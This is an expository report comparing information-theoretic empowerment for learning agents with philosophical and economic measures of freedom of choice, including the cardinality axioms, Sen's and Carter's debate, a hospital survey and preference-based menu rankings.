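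Empowerment can be infinite when quantities such as position, speed and force vary continuously. An agent that could set a position and read it back with perfect precision could encode an unlimited amount of information in the decimal places. Researchers therefore have to assume some noise or limited resolution, and the amount they assume affects the result.

The crudest approximation divides the range into bins, as the pole experiment did with 101 bins for the angle. Bin edges can create false differences. If positions are rounded to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 seems to have more options at 1.5, where a small step can change the rounded number, than at 1.0. Jung and colleagues avoid bins by drawing random samples of each action's results and estimating d(a) from them. The computation needed for each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, and Salge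 and colleagues considered the method too slow for robots.

A faster method assumes that small actions have proportional effects and that the noise follows a bell curve. The channel then splits into independent directions, and empowerment is the largest value of

½ Σᵢ log₂ (1 + ρᵢPᵢ)

where ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds in direction i, relative to the noise, and Pᵢ is the share of a limited budget of effort that goes there. A procedure called water-filling finds the best split by favouring the most responsive directions. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, used this approach to balance an inverted pendulum without a reward. A light push can tip an upright pendulum either way, whereas a hanging one only swings about its lowest point. They also stress that variety by itself earns nothing. A screen of random static has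 very high entropy, but adds no empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels.

For systems too complicated for these formulas, Gregor and colleagues train a second model to predict from the final state which strategy the agent was following. Accurate predictions mean that the strategies lead to distinguishable results. Prediction errors can only make the estimate too low, so the method gives a lower bound. The estimate covers only strategies the agent has learned. Gregor and colleagues think this is right, since a possibility is useless to an agent that can't learn to exploit it.

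### Which states score highly, and why seek them?

Empowerment leaves goals out because it is meant for an agent that does not yet know what it will need to do. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty because the ball could go either way. The 2008 paper considers an obvious counterexample, a task in which the pole is supposed to fall to the right. The upright position is still a good place to start, because an upright pole is easy to drop and a fallen one can't be raised. This argument supports starting in a state of high empowerment but gives no reason to stay there once a goal is known. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment.

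Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that highly empowered states are central in a specific sense. From any starting state, each strategy gives a probability distribution over later states. Empowerment is the largest divergence between any of these distributions and a single reference distribution, chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. It is like the radius of the smallest circle that contains everything the agent could bring about. The divergence is the quantity d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

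A central state in this sense need not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway gives access to areas that are otherwise closed. An agent seeking empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the enlarged space. In a room divided by a wall with a narrow doorway, the agent's horizon affected which states scored highly. When the agent gave little weight to later steps (a discount factor of 0.5), the doorway and the centres of the two halves all scored highly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the high scores centred on the doorway.

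Ji and colleagues explain the doorway in terms of the time that commitment saves. If four strategies lead reliably to four different places, an agent that picks one at random on each attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a given place, while an agent that commits to the right strategy needs one. The difference between the logarithms of these numbers, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits, equals the empowerment.

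They also test the idea that options prepare an agent for unknown tasks. They assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, and that the agent then picks the best strategy it has already learned. For a finite number of states, they prove that the agent's average reward has a lower bound that rises in proportion to empowerment. The assumption about rewards makes "everything else being equal" precise, since no state is more likely than another to be worth reaching.

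Even then, the state with more empowerment isn't always better. Suppose one traveller has two perfectly reliable services, and another has three, but one request in five goes wrong and leads to either of the other services with equal probability. The first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second about 0.66. But if the value of each service is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first traveller can expect 0.56 from the best request and the second 0.59, because the benefit of a third service outweighs the effect of the mistakes.

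The guarantee fails altogether in continuous worlds. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which an agent has any number of distinguishable strategies that all end within a tiny distance of each other. Empowerment then grows without limit, while any reward that varies smoothly from place to place is almost the same for every strategy. The guarantee also fails in finite worlds if some states are more likely than others to matter. An agent can then have arbitrarily large empowerment over things that barely affect its reward.

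## Is empowerment a way of counting options?

Klyubin and colleagues (2008) describe empowerment as a generalised form of mobility, the number of moves open to an Othello player. If empowerment is a kind of count, it should satisfy the three axioms from which Pattanaik and Xu derived the cardinality rule. The test below is this report's own.

The axioms compare sets of options, whereas empowerment is a property of a channel, so we first need to decide what an option is in a channel. The natural choice is a row of the table, which gives the probability of each outcome if the person takes a particular action. If we list the outcomes in the order train, red bus, then asking the careless clerk for the train is the row (0.9, 0.1), and asking for the red bus is (0.1, 0.9). A menu is a set of rows, and its empowerment is the capacity of the channel they form. The simulations in *Goal Revelation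 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also represent situations with one row for each action.

Two actions count as one option if they have the same row. Klyubin and colleagues also group such actions into a single "meta-action". The agent whose hundred actions all have the same result therefore has only one option.

### When nothing is random

Without randomness, each row leads to exactly one outcome. A menu of k different rows leads to k different outcomes, and its empowerment is log₂ k. Since log₂ k rises with k, empowerment ranks menus exactly as the cardinality rule does and satisfies all three axioms. The traveller's seven menus fall into the same three levels as before, now at 0, 1 and 1.58 bits.

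The logarithm does matter if someone adds up scores. Suppose a planner can give one village five services and another village one, or give them three and two. The first plan has the higher total in options, 6 to 5, but the second has the higher total in bits, 2.58 to 2.32. This is because a second service adds a full bit for a village that has one, while a fifth adds only 0.32 bits for a village that has four. The counting theorem only orders menus, so it does not settle which total is right.

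One argument for measuring choice in bits is that the bits for separate choices add up to the bits for the combined choice. A traveller who picks one of three services and one of two meals has six combinations, and log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 = log₂ 6.

### The axioms when outcomes are uncertain

*Indifference between no-choice situations* still holds. If only one action is available, an observer learns nothing from the outcome about which action the person took, so the capacity is 0, whether the action leads to a certain outcome or to a lottery. A traveller who can only take a reliable train therefore scores the same as one who can only accept whatever vehicle the clerk picks at random.

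A dead traveller would also have zero empowerment, the same as both of them. Klyubin and colleagues suggest representing death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, and Salge and colleagues write that, from the perspective of empowerment, having none is "equivalent to the agent's death". Anyone who dislikes the no-choice axiom because it ranks a single good option equal to a single terrible one will have the same objection to empowerment.

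*Strict monotonicity* also holds, because two different rows always have more capacity than one. If the person tosses a coin to choose between them, the overall distribution of outcomes is the average of the two rows. Because the rows differ, the uncertainty of this distribution, H(S), is greater than the average uncertainty of the two rows, H(S|A), so the mutual information is positive.

However, the gain can be tiny. A choice between the rows (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49) gives about 0.00007 bits of empowerment. The cardinality rule counts the second row as a full extra option, just as it counts a reliable bus added to a reliable train.

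The theorem implies that empowerment violates *independence*. Only the cardinality rule satisfies all three axioms. Empowerment satisfies the other two, but it no longer ranks menus by their size, because two requests to a perfect clerk are worth 1 bit and two requests to the careless clerk are worth 0.53 bits.

To see how, suppose the station installs a machine that always issues a train ticket, which is the row (1, 0).

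| Ways of getting a ticket | Number of options | Empowerment in bits | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the clerk for the train | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask the clerk for the red bus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask the clerk for the train, or use the machine | 2 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Ask the clerk for the red bus, or use the machine | 2 | 0.76 | 1.70 |
| All three | 3 | 0.76 | 1.70 |

The first two menus tie at 0 bits, so independence requires them to tie after the machine is added to both. Instead, they score 0.05 and 0.76 bits. The machine adds little control for a traveller who could already get the train nine times in ten, but much more for one who could previously only ask for the bus and now has a good chance of getting whichever vehicle they choose.

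Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence for ignoring similarity between options. An option adds little to empowerment if its likely results resemble those of an option already on the menu, which is close to what they wanted from a better measure. Salge and colleagues describe a practical use of this, in which a program has to shortlist a few action sequences for an agent. Without noise, two neighbouring end points are worth as much as two distant ones. A little noise makes the program favour sequences that end far apart, because their possible end states overlap less.

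But options count as similar here only to the extent that their outcome probabilities overlap. If the state includes the bus's colour, a reliable red bus and a reliable blue bus have no overlap, so having both gives 1 bit of empowerment, the same as having a train and a bus.

Empowerment also violates the half of independence that Foster wanted to keep, which says that adding the same option to two menus should never reverse their order. Compare a menu of two similar requests, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), with a menu containing only (0.1, 0.9). The first menu has slightly more empowerment, at 0.014 bits against 0. Adding the ticket machine to both reverses the order, raising the first to 0.11 bits and the second to 0.76. The reversal seems reasonable in this example, since the first traveller still has no good way of getting the bus, so it counts against Foster's condition at least as much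 as against empowerment.

Independence does survive when the new option leads somewhere that none of the existing options can lead. Suppose a reliable ferry is added to a menu with empowerment E, and the traveller takes it with probability q. The outcome always shows whether the traveller took the ferry, so the mutual information is at most

h(q) + (1 − q)E

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The largest value of this expression is log₂(2ᴱ + 1), which means that the ferry raises the effective number of options by exactly 1. The careless clerk's two requests go from 1.44 effective options to 2.44. Adding the ferry to any two menus that lack it raises both by the same amount and so preserves their order. Empowerment therefore still counts options whose outcomes do not overlap with the rest.

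### Extra options that add nothing

Without independence, strict monotonicity no longer extends to larger menus. Adding a row cannot reduce empowerment, because the maximum still includes ways of choosing that never use that row, but it may leave empowerment unchanged.

A row adds nothing to empowerment if the person could reproduce it by choosing at random among rows already on the menu. Asking for the blue bus when it was off the road amounted to a coin toss, so it left empowerment at 1 bit. In the ticket example, asking the careless clerk for the train adds nothing once the traveller has the machine and can ask for the red bus. The traveller could get the same odds by using the machine eight times in nine and otherwise asking for the bus. Ignoring such rows seems right, as they don't let anyone do anything new.

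Empowerment also doesn't count some options that give the traveller something new. Suppose there are two requests, which lead to the train, red bus and ferry with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With these two requests, empowerment is 0.45 bits. A third request, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), would double the traveller's chance of getting the ferry. No mixture of the first two could do that, since both give the ferry one time in ten. But adding the third request leaves empowerment at 0.45 bits.

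In the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the quantity d measures how far a row differs from the overall distribution of outcomes. A new row raises empowerment only if its d is greater than the menu's current empowerment. The third request has a d of only 0.06, so it adds nothing. If the rest of its probability were split evenly between the train and the bus, it would have to give the ferry about 40% of the time before it added anything.

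The cardinality rule does not have this fault. Someone who urgently needs the ferry would be glad to double their chance of getting it, and a count would at least include the extra option.

### Why noise does not make empowerment sensitive to quality

We might hope that a measure sensitive to probabilities would also be sensitive, at least indirectly, to how good the outcomes are. It is not, and the proof is short. Take any channel and rename its outcomes one-to-one, so that each outcome s becomes π(s) and keeps its probability under every action:

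p′(π(s)|a) = p(s|a)

For any given way of choosing actions, π(s) has the same overall probability in the new table as s has in the old one. Entropy is a sum over outcomes, and the new sum has the same terms in a different order, so H(S) does not change. Each row's entropy is unchanged for the same reason, so H(S|A) does not change either. The mutual information is therefore the same in both tables for every way of choosing actions, and so is its maximum, the empowerment.

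Any one-to-one renaming of the outcomes leaves empowerment unchanged, whatever the new names stand for. If the "red bus" in the ticket example becomes a night in a police cell, a traveller whose options are the machine and the request for the cell still has 0.76 bits. Swapping the train and bus tickets in the clerk's drawer is also a one-to-one renaming, so empowerment stays the same even if nobody tells the traveller. But if the state records only "some vehicle" for both train and bus, the two become a single outcome and empowerment falls to 0.

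Critics could trace the cardinality rule's insensitivity to quality to particular axioms. Dropping the no-choice axiom, for instance, allows a ranking that gives the train three times the weight of a bus. Empowerment can't be fixed this way, because its formula contains only probabilities. Making it sensitive to quality would require adding something, such as a value for each outcome or a list of goals.

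Noise changes how menus compare, but only by affecting how reliably a person can bring about each outcome. Two unpleasant outcomes that a person can bring about without fail give an empowerment of 1 bit, while two pleasant ones that the careless clerk mixes up one time in ten give 0.53 bits.

### Control and chance

Empowerment has one clear advantage over a raw count of reachable states. Suppose a clerk ignores all requests and draws lots among the train, the red bus and the blue bus. The count is 3, but empowerment is 0 bits because the requests have no effect on the outcome.

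The advantage comes from subtracting H(S|A). Suppose a traveller has two reliable services, and it rains on half the days. If the state records both the vehicle and the weather, there are four reachable states instead of two, and H(S) rises from 1 bit to 2. But H(S|A) also rises, from 0 to 1, because the traveller's request does not help predict the rain, so the difference is still 1 bit. Any other chance event that is independent of both the action and its result cancels in the same way.

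A count of distinct rows would also give the lottery clerk's customer only one option, so this extreme case does not distinguish empowerment from every kind of count. The difference is clearer when people have partial control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* uses 50,000 randomly generated tables in its simulations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Every action could lead to any outcome, so counting rows gives 8 and counting reachable states gives 5. The average empowerment was 0.585 bits, or about 1.5 reliable options.

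Other people's choices can also act as chance. In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) deducts their effects in the same way, using a related measure based on how people are expected to behave. Suppose three friends vote on whether to travel together by train or by red bus, and two of them vote by tossing coins. The third friend's vote is decisive only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The index that Basteck and Lojkine use applies to one set of votes by the others, and gives the third friend two options when their vote is decisive and one otherwise. The average over the coin tosses is 1.5. For empowerment, the third friend's two possible votes are the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which together are worth only 0.19 bits, or 1.14 effective options.

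The gap arises because the 1.5 comes from counting outcomes separately for each way the others might vote and then averaging, whereas the channel averages over the other votes first. Empowerment also falls much faster than the average index as a vote becomes less likely to matter, roughly in proportion to the square of the probability of being decisive. If the third friend were decisive only one time in ten, with the vote otherwise equally likely to go either way, the average index would be 1.1 and empowerment about 0.007 bits.

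What counts as chance also depends on what the person knows. If the third friend hears the other votes before voting, empowerment is 1 bit when those votes differ and 0 bits when they match, for an average of 0.5 bits instead of 0.19. The friend has the same vote and the same two possible outcomes whether or not they hear the others, so counting votes or outcomes would not show the difference. Salge and colleagues report the general result that knowing more about the world's state never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

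## Does a bad option add to a person's freedom?

If a night in a police cell replaces one of a traveller's two reliable buses, the number of options and the empowerment stay the same. Amartya Sen objected to this feature of the cardinality rule as soon as Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem, in a journal issue devoted to his work. The editors had invited him to reply, and in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, Sen (1990) argued that the rule would count a choice among three dreadful options as exactly as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones.

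Suppose one village has a fast train, a comfortable bus and a punctual ferry. Another has a train that runs ten hours late, a bus with no brakes and a ferry that leaks. Under the cardinality rule, people in both villages are equally free. If someone in the second village starts offering rides on a horse that throws its riders, people there count as freer, because they have four options instead of three. The rule also treats a traveller who can only take the bus with no brakes as being as free as one who can only take the fast train.

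The tie between single options is the easiest to defend, since neither traveller has a choice, even though one is much better off. This defence does not apply to the two villages, where everyone has a choice. But anyone who accepts the tie between single options and rejects the tie between the villages has to reject independence or transitivity, because together they extend the tie to larger menus.

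Sen's 1987 lecture, which compared countries by people's freedom to live long, suggests what he wanted instead. South Africa's national income per head in 1984 was $2,340 and Sri Lanka's was $360, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen called the ability to avoid premature death "a momentous capability", but in a list of options it would be one item among many.

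### Traffic lights and religious worship

The philosopher Charles Taylor had made a related argument in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). He criticized the negative view of freedom, which considers only interference. On that view, a new traffic light restricts freedom in the same way as a law against worship. Most of us would call the traffic light trivial and the law very serious, but counting the acts they prevent would make the traffic light the greater restriction. Drivers stop at red lights every day, while many people never worship and those who do may go only once a week. Taylor imagines someone defending communist Albania on these grounds, since it had banned religion but had few traffic lights.

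Taylor concludes that we can't say how free people are without judging which of their purposes are significant. He then argues that if some purposes matter more than others, people can be wrong about which of their own matter most, and their fears or resentments can make them less free. This worries many liberals, because a government might use the idea to restrict people in the name of their own freedom. However, we can accept that worship matters more than crossing a junction without accepting the rest of his argument.

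One reply is that Taylor counts the wrong things. A ban on worship rules out every way of life that includes it, while a driver stopped at a red light can still go anywhere a minute later. Suppose a believer has one free hour a day and can spend it at a service or on one of four other activities. There are then 5⁷ = 78,125 possible weeks. The ban leaves 4⁷ = 16,384 of them, a 79% reduction, while the traffic lights remove none.

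But this result depends on describing the weeks by the hour. Suppose the description also includes whether the driver crosses each junction immediately or a minute later. Ten red lights in a week then remove all but one in 1,024 of the possible weeks, which makes them worse than the ban. Someone who prefers the hourly description probably does so because a minute's delay doesn't matter much, the kind of judgement Taylor says we can't avoid.

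Counting longer plans also deals with part of Sen's objection. If there are four things to do in the city, three safe services give a traveller 3 × 4 = 12 plans for the day. Three services that kill their passengers give only three plans, because the traveller can do nothing afterwards. The count is therefore lower when options are bad because they close off others, but not when a journey is filthy or humiliating and the traveller still reaches the city with the same things to do.

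### Measuring the amount apart from the worth

Carter agrees that some options are worth more than others, but he thinks a measure of freedom should leave this out. His argument depends on the idea that freedom has non-specific value, in addition to its value for someone who wants to do a specific thing, such as take the train.

Carter argues that anyone who thinks freedom is valuable as such needs to measure it without using the worth of particular options. Suppose we try to meet Sen's objection by weighting each option by its worth, with 10 for the train, 6 for a good bus and 0 for the bus with no brakes. A menu of all three then scores 16, but calling this number the traveller's freedom only restates the total worth of the options. We already had reasons to provide the train and the good bus, and "it would increase freedom" adds no further reason, so we could drop the word "freedom" and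 talk only about good options.

One source of non-specific value is ignorance about what people will want. Suppose each option has a 10% chance of turning out to be what the traveller needs, independently of the others. Three options then give a 27% chance that at least one will do, and a fourth raises it to 34%. Because every option is equally likely to do, this chance depends only on how many options there are.

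This argument only works if we know equally little about every option. We may not know whether next year's travellers will prefer the train or the ferry, but we are much surer that they won't want a bus with no brakes. If the fourth option is that bus, and the chance that anyone will ever need it is one in a thousand, adding it raises the 27% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Our ignorance is therefore a reason to count options that might reasonably turn out to be useful, but only a weak reason to count dreadful ones.

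Carter could reply that non-specific value belongs to freedom as a whole and not to each additional option. A banknote, after all, adds to its owner's wealth even if the owner is about to lose it. But Cote's comparison of freedom with money seems less convincing for menus of options. One ten-pound note is as good as another, and its owner can exchange it for something useful, whereas a villager can't exchange the right to board a dangerous bus for a seat on a safe one.

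Freedom can also depend on the quality of the options without being a sum of their worth. Sen suggested including the alternatives in the description of a choice. Taking the train when there was also a good bus may then be different from taking it when the only alternative was likely to kill you. Someone who values the first more cares about choosing between serious alternatives, which neither the number of options nor the separate worth of each one captures. Carter's argument is strong against simple weighting but much weaker against this view.

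In Cote's view, the quality of people's options affects the non-specific value of their freedom but not how much freedom they have. A bus with no brakes would then give a traveller more freedom but add little or nothing to the value of that freedom. This accommodates most of what troubled Sen without changing the measure. Unlike many defenders of freedom, Cote has to show that freedom is valuable in itself, and accepts that this is controversial.

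Cote's thesis also describes the *diagnostic* value of freedom, which comes from what our choices teach us about ourselves. A villager who has always looked down on the ferry can discover that it suits her only if the ferry runs. This is a good reason to keep some options that people currently rate poorly, but not options that people can tell are terrible without trying them.

### Freedom without a choice

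In his other defence, Carter argues that Pattanaik and Xu presented the axioms as conditions on freedom of choice, which is different from freedom. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain more of one without gaining more of the other. A traveller who can only take the train is free to take it, since nobody prevents the journey, but has no choice of transport.

He thinks this distinction could settle the disputes over whether preferences and similarity matter to freedom. Applying it to the axioms shows how:

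- *Indifference between no-choice situations* is plausible for freedom of choice but much less so for freedom. On Carter's own measure, a person who can only cross a continent has more freedom than one who can only cross a room, because the effects extend further.
- *Strict monotonicity* is plausible for freedom, because a person who may now board the bus with no brakes can do something that was impossible before. It is doubtful for freedom of choice. Someone who has to pick between that bus and the train might well say, "I had no choice."
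- *Independence* has trouble with similar options on the second reading. A blue bus gives a person who already has a red one another action to perform, but hardly another choice to make.

Distinguishing freedom of choice from freedom removes much of the conflict between people's intuitions, since they may have been thinking about different things. But the theorem is still open to objection, because its proof needs the no-choice axiom and strict monotonicity to hold for the same quantity, and the first is most plausible for freedom of choice while the second is most plausible for freedom. Sen can still object that a measure of freedom of choice shouldn't count a dreadful second option as much as a good one, and there is no obvious reason why all one-option menus should give a person the same amount of freedom.

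### Do they disagree about the measure or its use?

Sen and Carter have more in common than their positions on counting suggest. In 1987 Sen distinguished three questions: how much freedom a person has, how much it matters to that person's well-being, and how it bears on the good of society and the rightness of actions. He thought it was a plain mistake to infer that people's freedom hasn't changed because they would still choose the same thing. Carter does not claim that more freedom is always better overall, or that it matters equally which freedoms people have. Both could therefore advise a planner to replace the brakes before adding another service.

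Carter and Sen disagree about how to measure freedom. Carter thinks we can say how much freedom someone has before judging whether their options are any good. Sen thinks the amount depends partly on how we value the options, so we can't measure it until someone has made that judgement.

Even if this dispute is only about the word "freedom", the choice of word may matter. The economist Frank Knight had said that people who can't afford something lack power, not freedom. Sen replied that the label might not matter, so long as we gave this "power" the importance it deserved. But he added that it may be unfair to define freedom narrowly and still draw on the appeal the word has in its broader sense. The same could apply to counting options. We can call a long list of dreadful options "a great deal of freedom", but people who praise freedom may not have had such a list in mind.

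The disagreement matters in practice when somebody tries to increase the number of options. Suppose a council can afford either one safe bus or three buses with no brakes. If it wants to maximise the number of options, it will buy the three dangerous ones. Carter can reply that the council should have considered safety as well as freedom. This is a fair answer if the council does weigh the two, but it doesn't help if the council has agreed to pursue only the number of options. So defending the count as a description of people's freedom does not by itself justify maximising it.

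### What people say about bad hospitals

The hospital survey by Ferreira and colleagues asked about freedom and overall value separately. Respondents compared two men who were identical except for their plans. Both needed low-risk surgery and four days of recovery, and all the hospitals were equally good at surgery. For each of 15 pairs of plans, respondents said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

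In the comparisons below, both men could use the same two good hospitals, and one man's plan also included a third hospital. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer about the larger plan. The rest thought the plans were equal.

| Ratings of the third hospital | More freedom | Less freedom | Better plan | Worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staff 80, comfort 75 | 75 | 7 | 60 | 10 |
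| staff 68, comfort 88 | 67 | 9 | 41 | 15 |
| staff 60, comfort 60 | 64 | 10 | 36 | 19 |
| staff 20, comfort 30 | 55 | 15 | 25 | 28 |

The quality of the third hospital affected both judgements, but the judgement about the plan much more. Slightly more respondents thought the worst hospital made the plan worse than thought it made the plan better. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some worried that patients might choose it by mistake.

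Another comparison set quantity against quality. One man could choose from three mediocre hospitals, with ratings between 50 and 72, while the other could only use one hospital, rated 81 for staff and 92 for comfort. Of the respondents, 68.5% said the man with three hospitals had more freedom, but 72.5% thought the other man had the better plan.

To find out which rules people were following, Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's answers with the predictions of 23 rules. Some rules use the number of hospitals, some the best hospital, and some the hospitals that a patient might reasonably prefer. Others combine these ideas or use the worst or average hospital. The researchers classified the answers about freedom separately from those about the overall plan.

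People make mistakes, so the method assumes that a person follows a rule most of the time but, with probability ε, picks one of the three possible answers at random. A random answer agrees with the rule one time in three, so the chance that any given answer agrees is

1 − ε + ε/3 = 1 − 2ε/3

For each rule, the method finds the value of ε that best fits the person's 15 answers. If 13 answers agree with the rule, for example, the best value is 0.2, because 2ε/3 then equals 2/15. The method then assigns the person to the most probable rule given the answers, breaking ties at random. Among rules that predict an answer to every comparison, this is the rule with the fewest misses, if all the rules were equally likely to begin with.

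By this method, 68% of respondents ranked freedom by rules based mainly on size, including 38% who simply counted. Another 11% used rules based on the best hospital, and 3% used rules based on reasonable preferences. For the overall plan, only 16% used size-based rules, while 37% used rules based on the best hospital and 16% used rules based on reasonable preferences. Results were similar across the ten countries, which included Brazil, China, France, Japan, Turkey and the United States.

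The rules fit the answers about freedom fairly well. The average ε was 0.21, compared with 0.70 when Ferreira and colleagues applied the method to random answers. For people classified as counters, it was only 0.10. Even in this group, just 85% said that the hospital rated 20 and 30 increased freedom, compared with 93% for the one rated 60 and 60. The fastest quarter of respondents were less likely to count, which suggests that counting was not a shortcut.

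The 68% figure overstates the support for ignoring quality, because it includes 20% who seemed to compare the number of hospitals first and use quality to break ties. These people would agree with Sen that three excellent options give more freedom than three dreadful ones, because the numbers are equal and quality breaks the tie. They would disagree with him only if there were more dreadful options than excellent ones. The survey did not include Sen's comparison. The closest comparison was between one hospital rated 80 and one rated 60, which a narrow majority judged equal in freedom.

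Ferreira and colleagues also looked for signs that people value freedom for its own sake. They used cases in which a respondent thought one plan gave more freedom but the other plan's best hospital was at least as good. In 48% of these cases, the respondent preferred the plan with more freedom. Of the respondents who faced cases where that plan's best hospital was worse, 34% still preferred it at least once. These results are closer to Carter's view than to the standard economic view that a menu is worth only as much as its best option.

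These results should be read with caution. Respondents were judging other people's plans, much as a policymaker would, and their answers affected no one. People may feel differently about menus they have to choose from themselves. Ferreira and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which participants valued a menu less than its best item alone. No plan in the survey had more than three hospitals, so we can't infer whether a twentieth option would seem as valuable as a second. The worst hospital was also unpleasant rather than dangerous, so the survey was a mild test of Sen's objection.

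The order of the questions had a small effect. When the question about the best hospital came first, 34% of respondents counted, against 42% when the question about freedom came first. This suggests that thinking about quality makes some people less willing to ignore it. All three questions appeared on the same screen, so being asked to name the best hospital might have led respondents to assume that "freedom of choice" meant something other than quality, but then more of them should have counted when that question came first.

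A survey can test claims about what people ordinarily mean by "freedom", but it can't show that counting is the right measure of it. Sen's objection appeals to our sense that it is absurd to rank a village with four dreadful services as freer than one with three excellent ones, but many respondents in ten countries did not find similar rankings absurd. Their answers about the overall plan are more relevant to someone deciding which hospitals to include, and only a quarter of respondents thought that adding the worst hospital improved the plan.

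## Can preferences repair the count?

Counting ignores preferences, so a bus with no brakes counts as much as any other option. An obvious repair is to bring preferences back into the ranking, and economists have tried this in several ways. These differ mainly in whose preferences they use and whether those preferences are known yet.

The simplest repair is the *indirect utility rule*, which ranks menus only by the option a person with known preferences likes best in each. If a traveller likes the train best, a good bus second and the bus with no brakes least, then {train} offers more freedom than {good bus, bus with no brakes}. Foster derives this rule from conditions that partly overlap with those for counting. He replaces the no-choice axiom with a requirement that one-option menus be ranked by the person's preferences. He also requires that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and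 at least as much as D, then A offers at least as much as B and D combined. Counting violates this last condition, since {train} ties with {red bus} and with {blue bus} but ranks below {red bus, blue bus}.

Ryan reports a shorter derivation that the economist David Kreps published in 1979. Suppose someone ranks all menus consistently, and adding menu B's options to menu A doesn't change A's rank whenever A already ranks at least as high as B. That person must be ranking menus by their best option.

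The drawback, which Sen pointed out for budget sets, is that removing every option except the most preferred one makes no difference. In Foster's example, Jill, a graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer, is just as free by this measure even if she can't become anything else.

### Combining quality with quantity

In *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) rank menus by both their best option and their number of options. Two of their rules are *lexicographic*, meaning that the second criterion only breaks ties on the first. The quality-first rule compares the best options and then the number of options, while the number-first rule does the reverse. A third rule, dominance, ranks one menu at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both criteria.

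| Comparison | Best option only | Quality first | Number first | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {train} against {good bus, bus with no brakes} | more | more | less | no verdict |
| {train} against {good bus} | more | more | more | more |
| {train, bus with no brakes} against {train} | tie | more | more | more |

All three combinations rank a village with three excellent services above one with three dreadful ones, as Sen wanted. But the last row shows that adding a dreadful bus still increases freedom. The lexicographic rules also allow no trade-off between number and quality. Under the quality-first rule, one excellent service outranks twenty that are almost as good, and under the number-first rule, four dreadful services outrank three excellent ones.

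The dominance rule avoids these extremes by leaving some pairs of menus unranked. With five options that a person ranks without ties, it does not rank about 10% of pairs.

Bossert and his co-authors also study a rule called *leximax*, which compares the best options, then the second-best, and so on. It ranks {train, good bus} above {train, bus with no brakes, leaking ferry}. The quality-first rule ranks them the other way because the second menu has more options. But under leximax, adding a dreadful option to any menu still raises its rank.

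Averaging a menu's size and quality allows trade-offs, but adding the same option to two menus can then reverse their ranking. Foster measures a menu's quality by how many of all the possible options its best option beats or ties with. Suppose menu A has three options and a quality of 7, while B has four options and a quality of 5. A has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. If both gain the same new option with a quality of 8, A's average becomes 6 and B's becomes 6.5. B is now ahead because the menus have the same quality and B still has one more option.

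### When tastes are still uncertain

These combinations don't explain why an option that the person will never choose should matter. Uncertainty about tastes provides a reason, much as an unreliable train gave the traveller a reason to want a bus. Kreps used this idea to explain why people like to stay flexible, and Kenneth Arrow proposed it in 1995 as a measure of freedom. If taste j has probability pⱼ and gives option a the value uⱼ(a), a menu is worth

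V(A) = Σⱼ pⱼ max uⱼ(a)

where each maximum runs over the options a in A. The traveller chooses a menu now, learns their taste later and then picks the best option for that taste.

Suppose the traveller is equally likely to be in a hurry or at leisure on the day, and values the services as follows:

| | In a hurry | At leisure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Red bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
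| Ferry | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The menu {train, red bus} is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and {train, ferry} is worth 10. Adding the red bus to {train, ferry} leaves its value at 10, because a traveller in a hurry still takes the train and one at leisure still takes the ferry. Any option that a traveller wouldn't pick from the enlarged menu under any possible taste also adds nothing, because it leaves all the maxima, and so their average, unchanged. A bus with no brakes is such an option if, under every possible taste, the traveller prefers something else on the menu.

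An option's contribution now depends on what else is available. By itself, the red bus is worth 6 and the ferry 5. Once the train is running, the ferry is the better addition because it covers the occasions when the train is a poor choice. This reversal violates even the half of independence that Foster accepts, but a planner would want to know about it.

One drawback is that the formula needs more than preference orderings. If we double all the values in the "at leisure" column, the order of the services under each taste stays the same. But the ferry's average rises to 10 and the train's only to 9, so the ferry moves ahead. Someone has to decide how a good day at leisure compares with a good day in a hurry, as well as how likely each is.

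The result about unpicked options also depends on timing. Foster discusses an example from Sen in which people must choose before they know their taste. A cautious traveller who must book in advance might take the red bus because it is never worse than 6. The red bus can then be the most useful service on the menu, although a traveller who knew their taste would never pick it.

Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives an example of a more serious cost. Ann is so loyal to the government that she would never criticise it, and everyone knows this. The freedom to criticise has no flexibility value for her, so taking it away would cost her nothing. Sher's solution is to combine this *option value* with an *access value*, which a menu has because it gives access to things that matter for freedom:

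value of a menu = α × option value + (1 − α) × access value

where α is between 0 and 1. If being able to criticise the government has an access value of 4 and α is ½, Ann loses 2 when the government removes the option.

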